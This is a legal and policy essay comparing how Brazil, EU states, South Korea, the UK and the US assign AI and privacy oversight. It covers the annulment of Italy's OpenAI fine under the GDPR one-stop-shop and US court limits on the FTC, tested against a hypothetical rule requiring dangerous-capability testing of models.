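In March 2026, Brazil's data protection authority began testing AI products with volunteers in a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. According to TozziniFreire, the three participants are Metatext, which makes a security platform for autonomous AI agents, Synapse AI, which makes a railway management system, and Prevvine, which makes a medical assistant. The first cycle focused on setting up the test environments and identifying difficulties. One finding was that the companies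 and the University of São Paulo's AI centre needed to communicate better. The sandbox was due to run until December.

Sector regulators have begun setting AI rules on their own. Anatel, the telecoms regulator, has written eight AI principles into its rules for operators. The Federal Council of Medicine has prohibited AI systems from giving diagnoses directly to patients. The council regulates the medical profession, so its rule can bind a hospital's assistant but hardly a general-purpose chatbot that gives the same answer to someone asking at home about a lump. Residual authority is meant to fill this kind of gap.

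### How EU countries chose their supervisors

Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the European AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and each member state names market surveillance authorities for most other AI systems, including high-risk ones such as those that sort job applicants. A privacy authority that gets this role in France or Poland therefore gains power over AI products but very little over the most capable models, whereas the ANPD would have power over both.

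For AI used in policing, border control and the courts, the Act already requires states to choose either a privacy authority or a body with comparable independence. In July 2024, the EDPB, which is made up of privacy authorities, recommended in its Statement 3/2024 that states consider its members for most other high-risk uses too, particularly those that affect people's rights. Longinidou, in *Are Data Protection Authorities the new AI Market Surveillance Authorities?*, quotes the EDPB's description of these authorities as "indispensable actors" in the safe deployment of AI.

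Few governments gave their privacy authority the leading role. Luxembourg came closest. A bill of December 2024 would make its privacy authority the default supervisor for systems that the AI Act regulates but no specialised regulator covers. In the Netherlands, the privacy authority and other supervisors jointly advised making the privacy authority the main authority for AI applications, alongside regulators with sector expertise. Germany's government preferred the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy. Spain created a separate AI supervisor, AESIA, and left its privacy authority's work largely unchanged.

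Italy is the most surprising case, because its privacy authority, the Garante, had taken more action against chatbots than any other. The Garante asked for the AI oversight role in 2024, citing its independence and its experience with fundamental rights. Law 132 of September 2025 gave the role to two government agencies instead. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) accredits and monitors the bodies that assess AI systems, and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) inspects the systems and imposes penalties. Financial supervisors oversee their own field, and the Garante keeps its powers over personal data.

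The law also requires AgID to promote innovation in AI and ACN to promote AI for cybersecurity. These tasks suggest that the government chose the two agencies because it wanted bodies that could encourage the industry as well as police it, and because it regarded AI security as closely tied to national security. An independent privacy authority is not especially suited to either aim. ACN has one advantage, since a cybersecurity agency employs people who look for ways to break software, which is closer to testing a model than reviewing a privacy notice is. But both agencies answer to the government. An agency under the prime minister is a questionable judge of AI that the government's own police buy, and the Act's independence requirement is hard to reconcile with this arrangement.

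### South Korea's separate ministry

South Korea's privacy authority barred DeepSeek in 2025, but the country's general AI law gives the main role to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which also promotes the industry. That law, the AI Basic Act, has been in force since January 2026 and imposes safety duties on developers whose models used at least 10^26 computing operations in training. The threshold does not depend on personal data, so it can apply to a model trained entirely on proteins or code.

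Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, and the ministry may hesitate to penalise Korean companies because it wants them to succeed. Even so, it can base its oversight on the model itself, which neither the Garante nor the ANPD could do in its best-known cases.

### The case for the design

The ANPD and its European counterparts have years of practice in supervising reluctant companies. Six days after Meta's new policy took effect, the ANPD ordered the company to stop, and Barbieri Advogados cite the case as evidence that the authority is willing to confront large technology companies. A new AI regulator would have to build this enforcement experience from scratch, which takes a long time. Brazil passed its data protection law in 2018, the ANPD began work in 2020, and by Barbieri Advogados' account it imposed its first significant sanction in 2023.

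Privacy authorities' existing powers also help. If a hiring system discriminates, a privacy authority can already demand records about the data behind it, and under an AI law it could examine the system in the same investigation. Longinidou points out that the impact assessments under the GDPR and the AI Act overlap, so one authority could spare companies some duplicate work. Extending a body that has offices, lawyers and procedures is also cheaper than creating one. In the memorandum accompanying its bill, Brazil's government stresses that the bill gives tasks to existing sector authorities without creating new ones.

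The independence of privacy authorities is a strong argument for having them coordinate oversight of the AI that governments use. A ministry that runs a system for detecting welfare fraud should not also judge whether the system is fair. Brazil's government bill weakens this argument by giving ministers control over the guidelines. It also limits the ANPD to issuing recommendations and technical notes when the authority questions public bodies about the data behind their high-risk systems.

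### The case against it

Critics can point first to the outlook of people who have spent their careers on individual rights, though such people can see other dangers too. ANPD (2024), commenting on an earlier draft of the bill, proposed adding content generation to the definition of an AI system, and the government's criteria for new high-risk uses include systemic damage to cybersecurity and harm to public health. But the criteria also include a history of causing harm, which an unprecedented danger does not have. An authority with a queue of complaints from identifiable people will also tend to deal with those before a risk that has not yet hurt anyone.

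Staffing is the more immediate problem. Barbieri Advogados describe the ANPD as a young institution with few technical staff and a much smaller budget than its European counterparts, and think meaningful enforcement of the AI law might not begin until 2030 or later. Longinidou also cites a lack of resources as a reason for caution in Europe, where privacy authorities already have many duties. Neither source gives figures, but the concern is plausible because the ANPD would have to coordinate every sector regulator and take on the residual cases while continuing to handle privacy and children's safety.

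The ANPD has also done little that resembles testing a frontier model. Its sandbox had three participants, all volunteers, and relied partly on a university centre. One participant worked on the security of autonomous agents, so the ANPD may be learning something useful. But supervising a company that wants help with compliance is very different from searching a model for a dangerous capability that its developer has missed or would prefer not to discuss. The power to accredit outside institutions might let the ANPD borrow some expertise in such testing, although the bill refers to access to data for audit and research and does not mention access to unreleased models.

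These objections are much weaker for the coordinating role. The ANPD needs good lawyers and some authority over other regulators to arrange a common form for reporting incidents, and it has or could soon have both. Residual authority demands far more, because it gives the ANPD the cases that no other regulator has prepared for. The present bills would give both jobs to the same body.

| Jurisdiction | Body | Legal basis | Residual authority over AI |
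|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, now | ANPD, for personal data | Data protection law of 2018 | None |
| Brazil, if both bills pass | ANPD as coordinator, with sector regulators | Bills 2338/2023 and 6237/2025 | ANPD, for activities with no sector regulator |
| Italy | ACN and AgID | AI Act and Law 132/2025 | None beyond the AI Act |
| Spain | AESIA | AI Act and national rules | None beyond the AI Act |
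| Luxembourg, as proposed | Privacy authority | AI Act and bill of December 2024 | Privacy authority, within the AI Act |
| Netherlands, as advised | Privacy authority, with sector supervisors | AI Act and a national law to implement it | None beyond the AI Act |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | AI Basic Act | None beyond the duties in the Act |

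## Court disputes over which authority may act

The Brazilian bills would set in advance which regulator handles which AI case. The EU did this for privacy cases in 2016, when it included the one-stop-shop rule in the GDPR. An Italian court has since relied on this rule to annul the fine on OpenAI.

### How the one-stop-shop works

Article 55 of the GDPR makes each national authority competent on its own territory. When a company with an EU establishment processes the data of people in several member states, Article 56 overrides this and makes the authority in the country of the company's main or only establishment the lead authority. Google, Meta, Apple and many other technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads on many of the largest cases.

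A company's headquarters counts as its main establishment only if it decides why and how the company processes personal data and has the power to carry out those decisions, according to RPC's *EDPB adopts opinion on “main establishment” of a controller in the EU* (2024). A company with no establishment in the EU, such as DeepSeek, has no lead authority, and every national authority may act against it.

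Under Article 60, the lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the EDPB settles the point and the lead authority must comply. In 2021, the DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million only after the EDPB had required a much higher figure than the DPC first proposed (PPC Land, 2026).

Other authorities can still act in three situations:

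- The case concerns only an establishment in their country, or substantially affects people only there. They must tell the lead authority, which may take the case over.
- The lead authority decides not to handle the case.
- People's rights need urgent protection. Article 66 then allows provisional measures on the authority's own territory for up to three months.

In June 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on when a national privacy authority may sue a company under the GDPR, in the *Facebook Belgium* case (C-645/19). Belgium's privacy authority had sued Facebook in 2015 for using cookies and invisible pixels to track people across the web, including people who had no Facebook account. Once the GDPR applied, Facebook argued that only its lead authority, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), could pursue it. The Court held that the lead authority is generally the one competent to act.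 Another authority may take a company to court only where the GDPR makes an exception, and only if it follows the cooperation procedures.

The Court also ruled that the lead authority may not ignore the other authorities. If the lead authority does not answer a formal request for assistance within a month, the authority that asked may take provisional measures without proving urgency. The Data Protection Commission received 1,015 of these requests in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

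### The Court of Rome's judgment

The OpenAI case turned on the order of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT without an EU establishment |
| 20 March 2023 | A bug exposes some users' data |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI sets up its subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante issues its urgent order |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante opens formal proceedings |
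| 15 February 2024 | The DPC recognises OpenAI Ireland as OpenAI's EU establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante imposes the €15 million fine |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the whole decision |

OpenAI gave the Tribunale di Roma ten grounds for annulling the fine. The first was that the Garante had lost jurisdiction on 15 February 2024 and should have sent the entire case to the Irish data protection authority.

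The Garante replied that an infringement belongs to whichever authority was competent when the company committed it. It had therefore kept the infringements that were over by 15 February, such as the failure to report the data breach, and sent the DPC its evidence on those still going on.

The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company acquires an EU establishment halfway through a case. The court therefore relied on the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), which is not binding law but which it regarded as an authoritative guide. Under the opinion, a company that creates its main or single establishment during a procedure benefits from the one-stop-shop. "Every pending proceeding" then goes to the new lead authority, unless the first authority has already reached a final decision, which the Garante did not do until November.

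The Garante cited the EDPB's statement that the questions before it "mainly" concerned continuing infringements. The court answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". It thought the EDPB had merely observed that a company is more likely to change its establishment during a long infringement than during a short one.

The court also objected on practical grounds that the Garante's distinction would leave companies unsure who their regulator was, because people could often dispute whether an infringement was over. A court would also have to study the infringements in detail before it knew which authority was entitled to judge them. The court rejected the Garante's argument from the rule against retroactive laws because the law had stayed the same and only the facts had changed. The judge found that none of the exceptions applied, and added that other European authorities with open cases against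 OpenAI had passed their files to Dublin.

The court decided that the Garante lacked competence, so it did not need to consider the other nine grounds. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, whether its privacy notices were adequate or whether the fine was too high. Each side paid its own costs because the questions were new.

One passage in the judgment fits badly with the rest and is probably best treated as an aside. The court cited two rulings by Italy's supreme court, the Court of Cassation, that based the Garante's power to penalise a company on the presence of a company or stable organisation in Italy. For this reason, ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) presents the judgment as part of a consistent line of case law. But if an Italian presence were always necessary, the Garante could never fine a foreign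 developer that served Italians from abroad, and the GDPR was written to cover such companies. The court also accepted that the Garante had opened the proceedings lawfully, when OpenAI had no Italian office.

### Whether anyone can still judge the launch

The word "every" in the EDPB's opinion supports the court. The court's reading of "mainly" is less convincing. The EDPB explained that it used the word because an establishment can change during an infringement only if the infringement lasts for some time. A missed deadline does not last in this way. OpenAI had 72 hours to report the March 2023 breach, and that period ran out before OpenAI Ireland existed.

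The EDPB's taskforce on ChatGPT seems to have understood the rule as the Garante did. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) quotes a footnote in the taskforce's May 2024 report, where the taskforce said that pending proceedings should move to the lead authority for infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature". Splitting a case by date is also workable. In *Facebook Belgium*, the Court of Justice let the Belgian authority continue its claims under the older directive about conduct that predated the GDPR. That ruling does not decide the point, because the law had changed in that case and had not in OpenAI's. But courts already determine when an infringement ended whenever a company argues that a claim was brought too late.

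Christakis and Monga (2026) argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the court explained how Italy's Garante lost competence over the launch of ChatGPT, but not how Ireland's DPC could have gained it. A lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in the EU, and OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. Christakis and Monga fear an "enforcement vacuum" in which no authority can penalise a company for what it did across the EU before it set up there.

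ADVANT Nctm is less concerned, writing that the case file "merely changes hands". The GDPR's wording favours Christakis and Monga, since it defines cross-border processing as processing in the context of an establishment's activities in the EU. The EDPB's opinion supports ADVANT Nctm, because it says the new lead authority continues the proceeding and may use the evidence the first one gathered. That would serve little purpose if the new authority could not then decide the case. The vacuum may therefore exist, but nobody has established that it does. Even if it does, the DPC could presumably still act for people in Ireland, as any authority can on its own territory.

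Only the Court of Justice can settle for the whole EU which authority may act, and an Italian appeal would be one way to bring the question before it. In June 2026, PPC Land reported that the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, could still appeal the annulment of its EUR 15 million fine to the Court of Cassation. In November, the case tracker for Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) still had the annulment as its latest entry and listed no appeal.

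### An office opened one day before the fine

Suppose an American developer with no EU establishment launched a chatbot without a privacy notice but published one six months later, which ended the infringement. Spain's authority has investigated, and on 10 June it will adopt a final decision to fine the developer.

| What the developer does | Under the Court of Rome's rule | Under the Garante's rule |
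|---|---|---|
| Gains a genuine main establishment in Dublin on 9 June | Spain loses the case, and a court can annul the fine | Spain keeps the case, and the fine stands |
| Gains it on 11 June | The fine stands | The fine stands |
| Rents an office in Dublin on 9 June but takes every decision in California | Spain keeps the case, because this is not a main establishment | Spain keeps the case |

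Where a fine stands, the developer could still contest the amount or the findings. But under the Court of Rome's rule, a difference of two days can determine whether a fine stands at all, even when the conduct and the evidence are identical.

A developer that wants to move its case to another country's authority has to do more than register a subsidiary there. The European Data Protection Board wants the company to prove that its establishment is real and has "a lasting purpose", and asks authorities to check. OpenAI needed nearly eleven months to get from setting up its Irish subsidiary to recognition by Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Italy's Garante took nineteen months to get from its urgent order to its fine, so a developer that starts when the authority first writes to it may well succeed, but one that waits until just before the fine will be too late.

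It is also somewhat unclear when an authority has "reached" a decision. The Garante adopted its decision on 2 November 2024 and published it on 20 December. The opinion does not specify whether a company that gained its establishment between adoption and notification would be in time.

Authorities can protect themselves by deciding the simple charges first. The Garante ruled on the unreported breach in the same decision as the much harder question of the legal basis for training. If it had issued a separate fine for the breach in 2023, that decision would have been final before the DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland, and the competence argument would not have applied to it. It would have been a small fine, about €320,000 going by the breakdown of the eventual penalty.

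### Choosing a regulator

PPC Land describes the OpenAI case as a sequence that other developers can copy: launch without an EU establishment, put up with any provisional orders, then set up in the country with the most sympathetic regulator before a final decision. This works whatever the developer's motive for setting up there. OpenAI created its Irish subsidiary four days after the data breach, but the breach was probably not the reason, because four days is very little time to plan a European headquarters. The court made no finding about OpenAI's motives.

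Critics think Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is lenient with companies. The privacy group noyb has complained that companies had paid only 0.6 per cent of the fines the DPC had issued against them. But the DPC, which has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, can collect a fine only after a court confirms it, and large companies appeal. The low rate of payment may therefore reflect slow courts as much as a lenient regulator. The DPC's challenge to a European Data Protection Board decision directing it to open new investigations into Meta is stronger evidence for the critics. The EU's General Court dismissed that challenge in 2025, according to Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission’s Annual Report*.

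The argument for a single lead authority is that it prevents conflicting orders. If the Italian authority told a developer to delete its training records because they contain personal data, and the Spanish authority told it to preserve them as evidence, the developer could not obey both. The problem is worse for a language model than for many other products, because the developer usually trains a single model for all countries and can hardly train it on both Italian and Spanish terms. A lead authority's orders are also easier to enforce because the company has its office in that authority's territory. The other authorities still have a say under Article 60.

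This argument is good for orders, which govern a company's future conduct, but much weaker for fines for past conduct. Italy and Spain can each fine a developer for what it did to their own residents in 2022, and the developer can pay both. If the total is excessive, a court can reduce the amounts. The Garante divided the case roughly this way, leaving continuing conduct to the Irish authority and keeping the conduct that had ended. This division seems to fit the purpose of the one-stop-shop better than the court's rule, although the court's rule is easier to apply.

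### What the Irish authority has done since

The DPC appears to have published no decision on ChatGPT's launch. Maples Group reports that the DPC continued its "regulatory engagement" with OpenAI, LinkedIn and Meta in 2025. The DPC's annual report lists three new inquiries for that year, none of them into OpenAI. One concerns X's use of Europeans' data to train AI models.

The Data Protection Commission usually deals with AI through engagement. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which companies discuss new products with the regulator before launch and the regulator tries to influence the design. In June 2024, this engagement led Meta to agree to pause its plan to train language models on Europeans' public posts. When Meta went ahead nearly a year later, it had improved its notices and objection process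 and added technical safeguards, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

The latest example came on 4 December 2026. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could see after users connected an email or messaging account. They have now committed not to, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), which does not name them. Such a commitment protects people sooner than a fine would, including those who only wrote to someone with an agent. But it sets no precedent, and outsiders cannot check whether unnamed companies keep their promises.

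Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has used its formal powers against X. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. In February 2026 it opened an inquiry into X over Grok's sexualised images of real people. But its capacity is limited. New cases rose by 45 per cent in 2025 to 16,160, and at the end of the year it had 295 staff for all its work, including supervising every company for which it is the lead authority.

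Pre-launch engagement can do little about a 2022 launch. No authority has yet ruled on whether OpenAI's use of people's data at that time was lawful.

### When a competition authority finds a privacy breach

The one-stop-shop divides cases among privacy authorities. Other kinds of regulator can still consider privacy when their own mandate requires it, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21) in July 2023.

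In 2019, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, told Facebook to stop requiring people to let it merge their Facebook data with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites. The authority reasoned that Facebook was abusing a dominant position, partly because the terms violated the GDPR. Meta, Facebook's parent company, objected that only a privacy authority could find a GDPR violation, and that its privacy authority was in Dublin.

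The Court held that a competition authority may find that a company's terms violate the GDPR if it needs that finding to establish an abuse of dominance. The competition authority must cooperate sincerely with the privacy authorities, a duty that Verfassungsblog (2025) describes as the Court's way of coordinating the two without making them interchangeable. It first has to check whether a privacy authority or court has already ruled on the same or similar terms. If so, it may not contradict that ruling, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law. If the position is unclear or a privacy authority is investigating, it has to consult the privacy authority and wait, but it may continue if it gets no answer within a reasonable time.

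The judgment lets other regulators act when a lead authority is inactive, but only in limited circumstances. A competition authority could examine a messaging service that makes users accept AI training on their chats, provided that the service is dominant in its market. It could not take over the Garante's case against OpenAI simply because the Irish data protection authority was slow. A newly launched chatbot may not be dominant in any market, and failing to report a data breach would be hard to treat as an abuse of market power.

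### Clearview and foreign developers with no local customers

The one-stop-shop works only if some European authority is competent. Clearview AI argued that the UK's Information Commissioner had no power over it. The UK has left the EU's system, so no lead authority elsewhere could claim the case.

Clearview is an American company that has copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet. A client uploads a picture of a stranger, and the software returns other pictures of that person, with links to where they appeared. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview just over £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in the UK. Some British police forces had tried the software, but by then Clearview had no UK customers. It served police and security bodies abroad, and their contractors.

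Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction. The tribunal accepted that Clearview's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK, which can bring a foreign company under UK data protection law. But it held that the law did not cover the activities of foreign governments or of Clearview, which worked only for those governments and their contractors.

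The Commissioner appealed to the Upper Tribunal and won in October 2025. The Upper Tribunal held that the exclusion the First-tier Tribunal had applied protects matters that EU countries had reserved for themselves, such as national security, and does not protect a private company merely because its customers are foreign states. It also interpreted monitoring broadly, to include automatically collecting and sorting data that somebody may later use to profile people, even if no human is watching and another organisation does the profiling. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal, which must treat the Commissioner as competent unless a higher court reverses the ruling. The First-tier Tribunal could still overturn the fine on Clearview's other objections.

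UK data protection law can therefore apply to a foreign developer with no British office and no British customers, but that doesn't mean it covers every model trained on British data. Clearview built its database so that clients could identify particular people. A developer that scrapes British websites to teach a model English, and sells the model only in America, is not obviously monitoring anyone. The Commissioner could argue that a model able to compile a profile of a named person comes close to monitoring, but the Upper Tribunal did not decide that question. If the developer offers its chatbot to people in the UK, the Commissioner doesn't need the argument, because offering them a service is enough for the law to apply.

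Even a regulator that wins on jurisdiction can find it very hard to collect a fine from a foreign company with no local assets, or to verify that the company has deleted anything. The one-stop-shop has an advantage here, because a developer with a real headquarters in Dublin has assets at risk there.

### Whether any fine on generative AI has survived

The day after the Rome judgment, the Cross-Border Data Forum published an article that summed up Europe's record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". The article limits this claim to the period when ChatGPT was first released to the public, from November 2022 to March 2023. The claim is correct for that period, since Spain, Poland, France and several German states also investigated but none had published a final decision on it.

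The claim is false as a statement about generative AI in general. The annulment of OpenAI's fine did not affect the Garante's €5 million fine on Luka, the developer of Replika. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on Luka's appeal, so that fine has been neither overturned nor upheld.

The Court of Rome's reasoning in OpenAI's case would help Luka, the maker of Replika, only if Luka had acquired a main establishment in another EU country before the Garante issued its decision. Otherwise the judges hearing Luka's appeal will have to rule on the substance. The Garante found that Luka, like OpenAI, had not identified a legal basis for processing personal data in time, so the appeal may produce a ruling on that question, which OpenAI's case did not.

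## Court limits on what US agencies may do

European courts have mostly had to decide which of several authorities may handle a case, while in the United States companies more often argue that Congress never gave the agency the power it is using. Even when a court finds that the agency has that power, it can still reject the money the agency demands, the wording of its order or its choice of tribunal. Several of the leading cases involve the FTC, whose commissioners the president has been able to dismiss at will since June 2026.

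### How courts read an agency's statute

Statutes are often unclear about things that legislators did not foresee. In such cases, American courts for forty years followed *Chevron* (1984), a case about whether an air pollution rule could treat all the equipment in a plant as a single source. A court first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the question. If it had not, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judges would have read the statute differently.

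The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), after fishing companies challenged a rule that made some of them pay for observers on their boats. The Court relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". It reasoned that unclear wording in a statute is often accidental, or reflects a question Congress could not answer, and does not show that Congress wanted the agency to choose the meaning. Courts must therefore find the statute's single best meaning. They may consider the agency's reading, especially where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise, but do not have to accept it.

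Congress can still give an agency discretion by telling it to define a term or fill in the details of a scheme, or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court then decides the limits of that discretion and whether the agency reasoned properly within them.

In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied *Loper Bright* to the FCC's net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites. The FCC had classified broadband as a telecommunications service, which it may regulate heavily. The judges interpreted the statute themselves, decided that broadband was an information service, and struck the rules down. Under *Chevron*, courts had upheld whichever classification the FCC favoured at the time.

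Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must point to "clear congressional authorization", not just a good reading of the statute. The Supreme Court first used the doctrine's name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), according to Venable's *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs with Justices Split on Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set emissions limits for power plants based on shifting electricity generation from dirtier to cleaner sources. It relied on a phrase in the Clean Air Act about the best "system of emission reduction".

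The Court rejected the EPA's claim of authority for several reasons. The EPA had never made such a claim before, and Mayer Brown (2022) notes that its new view would have turned a law about individual sources of pollution into one about the whole energy system. Congress had also repeatedly declined to adopt a similar programme. The Court accepted that the plan might be sensible, but that did not give the EPA the authority to adopt it.

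The justices disagree about how the major questions doctrine works. In February 2026 they struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs by six votes to three. Three of the six relied on the doctrine, while the other three reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. The first three refused to relax the doctrine in emergencies, because a government can use an emergency as a pretext for claiming more power. A president who called a dangerous AI model an emergency could therefore still need to show clear authority in a statute.

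### Money awards and vague orders

Scott Tucker ran a payday loan business that misled borrowers about what they would have to repay. The FTC sued under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows a court to grant "a permanent injunction", and won an award of $1.27 billion, according to Morrison Foerster (2021). In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorise such awards. The Court reasoned that an injunction controls future conduct rather than making up for past conduct. Other sections of the Act also allow refunds under certain conditions, which would make little sense if the FTC could avoid them by using Section 13(b).

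To get refunds for a violation of Section 5, the FTC must now usually obtain an order in its own proceedings and then go to court under Section 19, as Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains. The FTC can go straight to court if a company has broken one of the agency's consumer protection rules. The advocacy group Public Citizen, which had argued for a broader reading of the FTC's powers, complained in *Supreme Court Makes It Harder for the FTC to Protect Consumers* that the Supreme Court's decision would embolden companies.

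Courts can also throw out an agency's order for being too vague. LabMD, a medical laboratory in Georgia, had a file-sharing program on a work computer that exposed the details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC found LabMD's poor security unfair and ordered it to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit assumed that the security had been unfair but still threw out the order because it did not tell LabMD to stop any particular act. If the FTC had later accused LabMD of disobeying the order, a judge would have had to choose between rival experts' views of what "reasonable" meant, and might have punished LabMD for missing a standard it could not have known in advance. The FTC has since written more detailed security orders.

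### Jury trials and in-house judges

Many agencies can bring a case before a judge who works for the same agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, did this when it fined the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy $300,000 for fraud. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Court reasoned that civil penalties punish wrongdoing, which courts with juries traditionally did, and that securities fraud closely resembles the common-law claim of fraud.

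The Court kept an exception for "public rights", such as immigration, patents and the collection of revenue. It also declined to overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which had let a government commission fine a company for an unsafe trench. The Court said that case was different because workplace-safety standards resembled a "detailed building code" and had no equivalent in the common law.

The Fifth Circuit soon extended *Jarkesy* to the FTC. Intuit had advertised a version of its TurboTax software as free for "simple tax returns", which most American taxpayers do not have. The FTC first sued in federal court, where a judge refused a preliminary injunction. The agency then dropped that case, brought another before its own judge and won an order restricting Intuit's use of the word "free" for 20 years.

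In *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026), Judge Edith Jones wrote that deceptive advertising claims resemble fraud and deceit, so the FTC has to bring them in federal court, even though the order in this case demanded no money. The judges did not decide whether the advertisements were lawful. They considered only deception, which leaves open whether the FTC can still decide unfairness cases in-house.

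Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) points out that the ruling blocks part of the route to refunds that *AMG* had left open, because that route starts with an in-house FTC order. The Fifth Circuit covers only Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but a company can appeal against an FTC order in any circuit where it does business. Intuit, a Californian company, appealed to the Fifth Circuit, and a Californian AI developer could do the same.

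On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court limited *Jarkesy*. The FCC had imposed penalties totalling about $196 million on four phone companies over their handling of customers' location data. The Court upheld the procedure by eight votes to one, because the penalties were not binding. If a company refused to pay, the government could collect only by winning a new trial, with a jury if the company wanted one. The FTC cannot easily rely on this ruling. As the Court noted later that month in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the FTC's orders can bind a company, under threat of monetary penalties, before the case reaches a court.

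### The president's control of the FTC

When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it gave the five commissioners seven-year terms and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), reasoning that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democratic commissioners, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts.

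On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. It held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove the people who use it on the president's behalf. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and the Court considered all of this executive work. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the heads of other agencies, such as the Consumer Product Safety Commission, have almost certainly lost their protection from removal too. The Court left the Federal Reserve's position open.

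*Slaughter* left the FTC's powers intact. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, warned that the powers of independent agencies "have just been reassigned to the President". In *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), Gibson Dunn expects more White House influence over consumer protection, and policies that change more sharply from one president to the next. A president could use the ruling as easily to tighten supervision of AI as to loosen it. Companies also lose a defence that Intuit had raised, that the commissioners' job protection made the FTC's proceedings unlawful.

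### A testing rule for dangerous capabilities

None of these rulings concerned an AI model, but they indicate how a court might treat a rule about one. Suppose the FTC required developers to test, before release, whether their most capable models could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. Developers would have to send the FTC the results, and releasing a model without the tests would count as an unfair practice.

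The FTC has a stronger statutory argument than one might expect. Congress expressly let it write rules that define unfair or deceptive practices and include requirements to prevent them, which is the kind of delegation that courts still respect under *Loper Bright*. The FTC has also required tests before, in a 1979 rule under which manufacturers of home insulation must test how well their products resist heat flow and tell buyers the result. But insulation tests help buyers compare products, whereas weapons tests would mostly protect people who had never bought or used the model. A court might decide that harm to them is not injury "to consumers", and it would not have to defer to the FTC's view.

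The major questions doctrine is the most serious threat to the rule. The FTC would be using an old statute to screen a new technology before release, while Congress considered bills to create a regulator for that purpose. This looks much like the EPA's position in 2022. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a stricter scheme, in which developers need government approval before releasing a model, and concludes that it would need new legislation.

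The FTC could reply that its rule requires a test, not a licence. That makes the rule easier to defend but less useful, since a developer could report alarming results and still release the model. If the FTC added a ban on releasing models that failed, it could no longer argue that the rule only requires a test. A legally safer rule would prohibit developers from advertising a model as safe against such misuse unless tests supported the claim. That is ordinary deception law, but it would not affect a developer that made no such claim.

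The FTC would also have to follow the required procedures for writing the rule. It must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, which may be hard to show when only a few companies train such models. In July 2025 the Eighth Circuit struck down the FTC's "click to cancel" rule, which would have made online subscriptions easier to cancel, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis that Congress requires for costly rules. Mark and Scher think rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI even when an agency follows them.

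If the rule survived, *AMG* would not matter much, because the FTC could seek refunds in court for a violation and civil penalties for a knowing one. Refunds would be of little use, however, if the untested model had not yet injured any customers. *LabMD* would be a bigger problem, because an order to "test adequately" would probably fail. The FTC would have to name the tests, the passing scores and the deadlines. Developers could then follow the list while a new model acquired a dangerous ability that it did not cover, so the FTC would have to keep revising the list.

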